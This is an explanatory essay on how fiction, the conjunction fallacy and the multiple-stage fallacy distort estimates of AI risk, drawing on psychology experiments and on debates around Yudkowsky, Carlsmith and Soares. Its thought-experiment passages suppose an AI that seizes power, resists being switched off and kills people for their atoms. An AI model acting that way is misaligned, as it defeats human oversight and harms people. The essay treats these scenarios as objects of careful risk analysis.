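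For the *Doctor Who* scene, the scriptwriters chose a painter whom later generations came to admire. Most painters who despair of their work are never admired in this way, so the scene is a poor guide to how often such despair is wrong.

Another commenter saw no special problem with fiction, as long as readers remember which world the facts are about. The post's writer agreed but replied that remembering is the hard part. An action film can teach the value of grit, the writer said, but nobody should trust it on gun safety or CPR. Viewers can tell these lessons apart only if they already know something about guns and CPR, and few know enough about AI to do the same. The writer admitted that people who can tell what carries over have already done most of the learning.

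### The author as a witness

Yudkowsky describes making this mistake himself in a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone said that Vinge didn't seem to think so, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology in the book but isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that Tunç does not exist. The only fact was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, for reasons that might or might not include an honest forecast.

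Yudkowsky says that putting it like this gives Vinge's choice its proper weight as evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how small that weight can be. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Vinge would write a weak Tunç if he thought brain interfaces did little. If he thought they did a lot, he would still want a character that readers could follow, so suppose the chance was then 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A reader who thought both opinions equally likely should move to 60 percent in favour of Vinge expecting little. If Vinge was right about such things 70 percent of the time, the same reader should move from 50 to only 54 percent on whether the interfaces really do little, and would have learned much more by asking Vinge.

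Philosophers who write about learning from novels use a condition for a similar purpose. Gregory Currie and Kathleen Stock call a statement in fiction "non-accidentally true" if the author would have written something different had the facts been different, and would have written the same thing had only irrelevant facts been different. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, illustrates this with a sentence in A. S. Byatt's *The Children's Book*, which says that the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, branched out of another society in 1884. Byatt relied on historical evidence, so she would have written 1885 if the split had happened then, and would still have written 1884 if Queen Victoria had been slightly taller.

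Stokke argues that a reader who knows only that a sentence comes from a novel isn't justified in believing it. The fact that a book is fiction is a defeater, a consideration that takes away the support a belief would otherwise have. The reader needs further evidence to restore that support, such as knowing that the book is a historical novel by a careful author. Ordinary testimony is different, he says, because being told something is not by itself a reason to doubt it. A reader of Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* can learn that Thomas Cromwell's father was called Walter, but only if she has reason to think Mantel kept to the record. Having a real person as the hero is not reason enough, since *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter* has one too.

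Jones likewise holds in *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction* that beliefs people pick up from fiction lack the kinds of justification that most of their beliefs have. The problem is worse for stories about the future, because a novelist can't look up 2050 the way Byatt could look up 1884.

A defeater of this kind removes a reason to believe something without giving a reason to believe the opposite, which fits a likelihood ratio of 1.

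### Thinking a story through

Stokke also reports a distinction that the philosopher Tamar Gendler drew in 2000 between two ways of learning from a story. In the first, which she called narrative as clearinghouse, readers accept facts that the author knowingly put into the story, much as they would take a friend's word. In the second, narrative as factory, they notice something by thinking about the story, much as an engineer learns from a model.

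A reader of Yudkowsky's essay described a good example of fiction prompting useful reasoning. In Asimov's stories, a law forbids robots to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. She thought about what would happen if engineers built this law into real robots. Rock climbing, ice cream and childbirth all carry some risk of harm, so the robots would have to lock everyone in padded cells and stop them from having children. When she later met the argument that an AI might follow a well-meant rule to a terrible end, it didn't seem crazy to her. Her reasoning doesn't depend on Asimov's plots, so people who have never read him can check it.

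Lessons about life are harder to check. On one view Stokke mentions, *A Christmas Carol* teaches that greed leads to unhappiness, but Scrooge is unhappy because Dickens made him so. A reader convinced of the lesson must be drawing on greedy people she has known. In *Can literary fiction be suppositional reasoning?*, Plumer defends the idea that some works of fiction are reasoning from a supposition to a conclusion, though "only with much qualification".

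The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment much like Bostrom's giant calculator, except that the machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, though postage stamps would work just as well. It is as fictional as *The Terminator* and less realistic in its details, but a philosopher who uses it has to defend each step. Asked why the machine would keep going after the first million paperclips, the philosopher can answer that its goal has no upper limit. Asked why it would harm people it has nothing against, the philosopher can answer that they might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful atoms. If a listener rejects any of these answers, the argument fails.

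People can also misuse thought experiments. Yudkowsky describes a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence, with the example of someone who says that if you went to the end of the rainbow you would find a pot of gold, which proves his point. Anyone who says that the paperclip machine would kill everyone, and that this proves AI is dangerous, makes the same mistake. The machine kills everyone because the person telling the story expects it to. The thought experiment is useful because it makes that person's reasons explicit enough for others to attack.

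### When a story may change a belief

These replies to Yudkowsky still allow a fairly simple test, which is whether someone would keep a belief drawn from a story after hearing an equally good story with the same setup and the opposite outcome. Sometimes the other story already exists. In *WarGames*, which came out a year before *The Terminator*, a military computer with access to nuclear missiles works out that nobody can win a nuclear war and stops trying to start one. Someone who expects such a computer to attack because of *The Terminator* needs a reason to ignore *WarGames*, and that reason has to come from outside both films.

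A belief that fails may still be right, but its holder has to look for other support. Depending on what the story contributed, the next step is one of these:

1. If the story raised a new possibility, estimate its probability from other sources, as if a dull memo had raised it.
2. If the author seems to know something, find out what the author relied on, and whether the story would have been different had those facts been different.
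3. If thinking about the story led to an argument, write the argument down without the characters and see whether each step holds.
4. If the story changed how good or bad an outcome seems, revise that judgment and leave the probability alone.

The woman in Asimov's case passes, because her point about childbirth would still stand if the robots in the story had turned out to be harmless. The Borg case fails, because a viewer who had instead watched a series about kind, cheerful people with computers in their heads would have no view about brain interfaces unless she had some other reason for one.

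### The charge against Yudkowsky's own story

Yudkowsky later wrote "On Fleshling Safety", a dialogue of about 23,000 words, and some readers accused him of committing the fallacy he had named. In it, two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about the humans, or "fleshlings", on a distant planet. Trapaucius last saw them 20,000 years ago, when they had bows and arrows. He is sure that they are too slow and stupid to be dangerous, and that they would obey him anyway because he started the process that created them. Klurl thinks he can't rule out that they have built nuclear weapons by now. When the robots arrive, they find that the humans have built them, and a woman they capture starts deceiving them. Trapaucius stands for people who think AI systems will stay obedient.

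One critic objected that Klurl keeps guessing right without good grounds. Klurl thinks of the division of labour, markets and nuclear weapons because Yudkowsky knows human history. The critic parodied this with two characters discussing a random number generator. One worries that the next number will be 8,888,888,888, and the other gives silly reasons why it won't be. When that number comes up, the worrier looks wise, though the result doesn't make his worry any better founded. Yudkowsky had introduced his own dialogue as best considered nonfiction in a fictional frame, which the critic thought made the problem worse.

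A defender answered that Klurl never predicts any of these things and only denies that Trapaucius can exclude them. The defender also argued that human history is the one source of examples that avoids the fallacy, because it happened. If Klurl's examples had been invented, readers could have doubted that they were possible. The critic replied that a story can be made of real things and still be unfair. Prayer and lottery wins are both real, but a story in which a man prays and wins the lottery is still fictional evidence for prayer. The defender agreed and offered an example of a fair story, in which someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. That ending is more typical of real life than the lottery win, so whether a story is fair depends on how the world works. On this view, when critics found the dialogue misleading, their real disagreement with Yudkowsky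 was about AI.

The defender has the stronger argument about what the dialogue sets out to prove. Suppose the robots had landed and found the humans still hunting with bows. Klurl's complaint that Trapaucius was too confident would still hold, so it passes the test. The impression that Klurl could see what was coming would not hold, and the defender conceded that some readers might come away with it. Humans did get from bows to bombs in that time, which shows that it can happen but not how often it would. Everyone who reads the dialogue lives on a planet that produced a technological civilization, but as another reader pointed out, very few of many planets seeded with simple life might ever do so.

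Another weakness is that Yudkowsky wrote both sides, and changing the ending would not reveal it. Trapaucius believes that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. One commenter noted that people who trust current AI systems generally argue instead that developers trained the systems on human writing and then to follow instructions, and that this worked well enough. Klurl defeats Trapaucius without having to answer that argument.

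## Why a detailed scenario seems more likely than a vague one

A story needs details, and each detail makes it less likely that the story will come true. In *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war in August 1997. It was always at least as likely that some military computer would start a nuclear war at some time, because Skynet's war would have counted as one. In general, for any two events A and B:

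P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The two sides are equal only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. The rule holds no matter how A and B are related, and it applies to events that have never happened.

People easily make the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems.

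### Linda, a die and a diplomatic crisis

In Tversky and Kahneman's well-known Linda problem, students read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of 88 undergraduates, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller." Of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and statistics, 85 percent made the same mistake.

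Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a picture one already has. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist makes the statement sound more like her. When they left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

The mistake also appeared when money was at stake. Students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones, which the experimenters would roll 20 times. A student won $25 if her chosen sequence came up in consecutive rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence. It has a higher share of green, so it looks more like what the die would produce, but it can't come up unless the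 shorter one does. In any given run of rolls, the shorter sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.82 percent, and the extra green cuts this to about 0.55 percent.

Professional forecasters did no better with world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14 percent. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. (Both are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.)

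No analyst saw both questions, so none of them was inconsistent, and part of the gap may come from reasonable judgment. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland learned from the question how a crisis might start, and could sensibly raise her estimate, just as a viewer can sensibly take a new possibility from a film. On this reading, the analysts who saw only the shorter question guessed too low because they had overlooked a route to the crisis. Anyone who finds a detailed scenario persuasive should therefore check that their estimate for the general event is at least as high.

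Adding a cause or motive is especially effective at making a scenario seem likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by probability. On average, students ranked the claim that he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police above the claim that he killed an employee, although the second claim covers every possible motive. Films about an AI that attacks people usually give it a motive, which may make the attack more believable to viewers.

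Yudkowsky cites a 1993 study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home. A second group would pay $13.90 for cover on the flights in both directions, and a third would pay only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, which included both flights. A terrorist attack at some point during a trip may have been harder to picture than an attack on a particular flight.

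Tversky and Kahneman wrote that representativeness favours "outcomes that make good stories or good hypotheses". This is close to Bostrom's good-story bias, except that a detailed scenario can mislead someone who has heard it only once. They also saw why honest forecasters supply details. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent is more useful than a forecast of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

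### Whether the wording is to blame

The students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, because it appeared next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." In that case, choosing the longer statement as more likely would not be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. The share of students making the mistake fell, but only to 57 percent. When they asked students which statement they would rather bet $10 on, 56 percent made the mistake.

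They also asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 percent ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom. When asked, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not assumed that the patient would have only the symptom listed. Yudkowsky notes in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that this misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers either, because each forecaster saw only one statement.

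Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages made much more difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the combination. The share dropped to 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

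The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies. One explanation is that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including something like "believable", whereas "how many out of 100" has only one. Students who took "probable" to mean "believable" would have given a sensible answer to a different question. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of their 1996 exchange, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings.

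Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experiment meant to disprove it, and he cited a 2002 summary by Sides and colleagues. That is fair if it means that nobody had eliminated the effect. But in the 1983 experiments alone, the share of people making the mistake ranged from 11 percent on one version of the heart attack question to 100 percent on one of the physicians' problems. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce the mistake, and they said that the results don't show how common it is in ordinary life.

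People usually discuss an AI catastrophe as a single event, which is the format that produces the most mistakes. Anyone can instead imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many an AI system takes control of the world, then in how many of those it does so by the steps in a particular story. It is then hard to give the story the bigger number.

### Fifty ways for something to go wrong

People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Yudkowsky gives the example of seven events that each have a probability of 90 percent. If the events are independent, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If each event instead has a probability of 10 percent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent.

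A new company has to get its funding, staff and customers right, among other things, and one serious failure can ruin it. Yudkowsky suggests that misjudging the chance of getting all of these right may help explain why only 44 percent of new ventures survive for four years. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about planning. It is easy to imagine a careful plan succeeding, because success is one sequence of likely steps. But a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and people who imagine only a few of them will be too confident.

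Suppose there are fifty independent routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1 percent chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A person who examined the routes one at a time and correctly judged each very unlikely could still be wrong to feel safe.

The total probability of an AI disaster depends on how the routes to it are related, and they are probably not independent. They may all need the same condition, such as an AI system that can outwit its makers. If that condition has a probability of 10 percent, and each route has a 10 percent chance once it is met, each route has an overall chance of 1 percent, but the total can't exceed 10 percent however many routes there are.

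| Relation between fifty routes of 1 percent each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| Independent of one another | 39% |
| All need a condition that has a 10 percent chance | 10% |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% |

Yudkowsky argues that human extinction could result from any one of several technologies or from something nobody has foreseen. He adds that a list of alternatives makes an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". He also quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers summing up a case tell the jury one connected story and avoid saying that one of several things must have happened, though this is more probable than any single account.

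### Takeover stories and reassurances

A detailed account of an AI takeover is very unlikely to come true exactly as told. Suppose it has ten details, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before it. The whole account then has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The same reasoning applies to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025, and to any other forecast with that many details. The low figure is no reason to think that takeover in general is unlikely, because most of the details could change without preventing one.

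A sceptic might show that one part of the story is impossible, for example that no AI system could make the virus it describes. If that story were one of fifty independent routes to takeover, each with a 1 percent chance, ruling it out would lower the total probability from 39.5 to 38.9 percent. The sceptic would do far better to challenge something that every route needs, such as an AI system's ability to outwit its makers. If no system will ever be able to do that, all the routes that depend on it fail together. People who worry about takeover, in turn, can't answer every objection by saying that there are many other routes, unless they can describe some and say why those are plausible.

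Detailed reassurances are misleading in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines someone who says not to worry about war with nanotechnology, because a United Nations commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading until there is a shield against every kind of attack, and keep this up indefinitely. The plan fails if any part of it fails, even though the detail makes it sound thorough. Someone might similarly say not to worry about AI, because developers will notice dangerous behaviour during testing, they will delay the release, competitors will do the same, governments will enforce the delay, and researchers will then fix the problem. If each of these has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only about 59 percent.

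Some lists of safeguards are different because any one item would be enough to prevent a disaster. If five such safeguards each had an independent 50 percent chance of working, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. Adding another makes people safer, unlike adding another necessary step to a plan, which makes the plan more likely to fail. Someone who hears a long list of reasons not to worry should ask whether everything on it has to go right or one item is enough.

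Vivid scenarios also affect which threats people will pay to prevent. Yudkowsky thinks people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China from starting a nanotechnology war than for a defence against nanotechnology attacks from any source, although the broader defence is more useful. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such overly specific scenarios "movie-plot threats".

### The multiple-stage fallacy

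People who know about the conjunction fallacy may be tempted to respond to every alarming prediction with what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, this means listing several stages that an outcome must pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. People can do this to almost any prediction, including ones that come true.

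The article's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplied together, those odds gave Trump less than a 2 percent chance of the nomination. By late March 2016 he had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent. Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The clearer mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have no better than even odds at the fifth.

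Splitting an outcome into stages can make it seem too unlikely for three reasons. The probability of each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much those events would change their minds. They also overlook ways to reach the outcome without passing every stage. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no contest at the party convention, which Silver had counted as the sixth. Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 percent. If an event with a true probability of 60 percent is split into six equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 92 percent. Someone who thinks it immodest to go above 80 percent will get at most 26 percent, and she can make the total as small as she likes by adding steps.

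Arbital quotes Yudkowsky calling this "a doomed methodology" that nobody should use. The article adds that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find the error more persuasive.

### The 5 percent estimate

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, which split the danger into six claims. The first is that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them, and the third is that making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control,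 and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six claims and got about 5 percent.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, suspected that the method had produced Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 percent, which yields about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had used both a six-step and a three-step version, and 5 percent falls between the two figures. Soares gave the three steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, which comes to 77 percent.

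Soares then tried the six-step version himself and got 69 percent. Although he had written at length about the fallacy, adding steps still lowered his estimate by eight points. But the number of steps can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent, because he and Carlsmith disagreed about the steps themselves. Soares expected AI systems to become dangerous sooner and thought it would be much harder to make them safe.

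Soares also objected that Carlsmith had listed the steps needed for catastrophe but not the steps needed for survival. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival would be only 22.5 percent. Soares didn't hold these numbers. He used them to show that an outcome can look unlikely simply because someone has split it into requirements. Carlsmith answered that the three conditions aren't all necessary, since people might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

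Carlsmith could make the same strong defence of his own list, because some claims do need several things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him. In the comment thread on his draft report, he wrote that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how much it assumes. He thought the last three of his six claims would hold in nearly any disaster of this kind, and that disasters in which one of the first three was false made up no more than about half the risk. If they made up exactly half, his 5 percent estimate would become 10 percent.

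Soares thought the steps were linked, because if the first few come true, some common cause probably makes the rest likely too. Carlsmith agreed this could happen but doubted it had much effect here. He saw little connection between how hard it is to make an AI safe and how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. The best common cause he could think of was that Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

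### Should people multiply at all?

Yudkowsky also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that someone frozen after death would one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he knew of no other realistic route to revival. He had wanted the odds to be high, since he planned to sign up if they were. He accepted that it is hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who pass each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. Businesses have data for each step, though, which nobody has for an AI takeover.

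A commenter on Carlsmith's draft said that good forecasters often split a question into steps, though he thought his own longest chain had four. He suggested that splitting questions this way helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash. He also warned that someone could list several paths to an outcome, find each "not-too-improbable", and wrongly conclude that the outcome is very likely.

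The essay *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses the same danger, which also applies to the fifty routes. Few people would call a route to disaster 0.1 percent likely when 1 percent already sounds tiny. If the right figure for each route were 0.1 percent, the total would be about 5 percent instead of 39, and hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether 0.1 or 1 percent is right.

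## What experiments show about fiction changing beliefs

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assume that a story can change what people expect even when they know it is fictional. In his chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky supports this with laboratory experiments involving numbers, words and a shop sign, but none of them used a story. Psychologists have since repeated some of these experiments, with mixed results, and other researchers have tested stories directly.

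### Anchoring

Yudkowsky's main example is Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. (His 2006 draft mistakenly gives the lower number as 15.) The experimenters asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65, although people believed the number was random. This effect of an initial value on a later estimate is called anchoring, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it. In another experiment Yudkowsky cites, people estimated the year Einstein first visited the United States after first considering a suggested year. The absurd year 1215 influenced their estimates as much as the plausible year 1905 did.

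*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated tests of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring replicated, with large effects on all four questions used to test it. However, the anchors were true statements, for example that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or that it is less than 6,000 miles away, so people could sensibly have treated them as hints.

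Yudkowsky asks how much stronger the effect of a whole book or television show must be, if a brief anchor can do this much. The comparison is shaky because the wheel in the original anchoring experiment gave people a number on the same scale as the answer, and the experimenters made them compare the two, whereas *The Terminator* contains no probability. The evidence that numbers sway people's estimates is also much weaker when people merely come across the numbers. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) tested effects of this kind with larger samples and found little or nothing. A film someone saw years ago is more like the restaurant's name than like the wheel. An interviewer who asks whether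 AI will turn out like *The Terminator* comes closer to the original experiment, because the question makes people compare the future with the film.

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), an online critique, describes a 2023 survey by that institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they gave it as 1 in some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Few people would think of writing 0.000007 percent, which may explain part of the gap. A study of whether a film changes such estimates has to use the same format throughout.

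Yudkowsky also cites a 1998 study by Brian Wansink and colleagues as an example of anchoring in a real shop. Shoppers bought more cans of soup when a sign limited them to 12 each. The evidence for anchoring doesn't depend on this study, which is the weakest of the three. In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The soup study is apparently not one of them, and its result may be right, but it isn't reliable evidence without an independent replication.

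### Priming and availability

Priming means that encountering one thing makes related thoughts come to mind more easily. In his essay on fictional evidence, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that glimpsing a single word can prime people and strongly influence their probability estimates. He then asked how much damage a two-hour film could do.

This claim combines a solid finding with a doubtful one. People recognise the word "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor", and psychologists have confirmed effects of this kind many times. Yudkowsky's essay *Priming and Contamination* describes a similar effect, in which a fleeting image primes associated words for recognition. The doubtful finding is that such cues also change people's decisions and behaviour. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated a famous experiment in which students walked more slowly after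 working with words related to old age. The effect disappeared with automatic timing and returned when people who expected the students to be slow timed them by hand. The two experiments that clearly failed in Klein's project also tested priming, one with an American flag and one with money.

*Priming effects are fake, but framing effects are real* (Jacobine, 2025) links to an argument that researchers used to treat priming and framing as two examples of how easily barely noticeable influences sway people's judgments. Priming research in social psychology then had a series of major replication failures. Framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words, has held up much better. These results weaken Yudkowsky's argument that a film must have a large effect because a single word does, but not his worry about the questions journalists ask, which is about framing.

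The evidence for availability, the reliance on examples that come easily to mind, is mixed. In a 1973 study by Tversky and Kahneman, most people thought that R was more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, although the reverse is true. Availability would explain this error because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But the study tested five consonants that are all more common in third place, whereas most consonants are more common in first place. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the real frequencies, without the bias that availability predicts.

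The evidence on causes of death is closer to Bostrom's claim. People in a 1978 study thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up compared such errors with the deaths that two newspapers reported and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. These high correlations don't show that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may both find murders more interesting than strokes. The newspapers also reported a biased sample of real deaths, whereas a viewer who overestimates robot wars has counted cases that never happened.

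### What people learn from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, asked students to read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false. On a later general knowledge test, the students gave more correct answers if a story had contained the right answer and more wrong ones if it had contained an error. Some came to believe that they had known the wrong answer before the experiment. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning Errors from Fiction*, found that warning readers about errors did not reduce their reliance on them, but having readers judge whether each sentence contained a mistake did.

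This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowing a story is fiction gives little protection. But the errors were about facts such as a country's capital, which novelists usually get right. Readers therefore have some reason to trust novelists on such facts, but not the same reason to trust the plot. A viewer may pick up a false idea from *The Terminator* about how computers work without becoming more likely to expect a nuclear war.

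Green and Brock (2000) tested how stories influence beliefs in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, where "transportation" means becoming absorbed in a story. In their best-known story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held more beliefs that fitted the story, including about violence and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The first experiment had 97 people and the third had 274.

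In these experiments, people who already feared psychiatric patients may have become more absorbed in the story because of that fear. To deal with this, Green and Brock ran a fourth experiment, with 258 people, in which some readers got instructions that made it harder to become absorbed. Those readers agreed with the story less. Calling the story fact or fiction generally made no difference. A label about the author may matter more. *I ChatGPT*, by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, describes research suggesting that people are less likely to get absorbed in a story if they think an AI wrote it.

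Most of these experiments measured beliefs soon after people finished reading. An effect that faded within days could hardly explain how decades-old films influence views of AI. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a story containing false claims or an unrelated story. The false claims were more persuasive after two weeks than just after reading. People's certainty in their beliefs fell at first, then recovered. One explanation is that people remember a claim but forget that it came from fiction. With only 81 people, the growth over time is much less certain than the immediate effect.

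Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many studies in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*. They found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, from 37 studies with 7,376 people. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) between people who were exposed to the story and people who weren't. The average person exposed to the story would agree with it more than about 63 percent of those who weren't. Their results on whether fiction works differently from true stories were mixed.

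An effect of 0.35 standard deviations matters but is modest. If people's estimates of some danger had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect would move the average estimate by 7 points. This is only an illustration, because most of the studies asked how strongly people agreed with a statement, which doesn't translate into a probability.

Stories can also change what people approve of. In the experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in government. A film about AI might similarly change what people think a government may do to stop AI without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

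### Killer robots and robot films

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding to, call them "killer robots". Supporters accuse these opponents of exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the label in a survey and found that it did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then studied the films themselves in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised on Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and series they had seen, including some with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. Neither being reminded of the films first nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect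 on views across the whole sample.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and reminding them of the genre strengthened their opposition. But few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their fears in their own words. Carpenter and Young concluded that films influence a small group of fans, while most people oppose the weapons for other reasons.

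The two results for fans are different kinds of evidence. Carpenter and Young did not decide who watched science fiction, so people who already distrusted machines may have chosen such films, or something else about fans may explain both their viewing and their distrust. They randomly assigned the reminder, so the stronger opposition among reminded fans is experimental evidence. But researchers who look at several groups after finding no overall effect will sometimes find one by chance, so this result needs replication.

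The lack of an overall effect also shows less than it seems to. There is a common rule for how many people an experiment needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

With 500 people in each half, the smallest effect that Carpenter and Young could expect to detect was about 0.18 standard deviations, and a reminder of films might well have a smaller effect. They also didn't test the effect of watching the films. In the 2016 CBS News survey that *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites, only about a fifth of respondents had seen none of the AI films listed, so any effect the films had on most participants probably came before the experiment.

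Wording did change opinions in other research on autonomous weapons. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that public support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more necessary. This is a framing effect, but the framing gave people a relevant reason to support the weapons, whereas calling a weapon a killer robot tells people nothing new about it.

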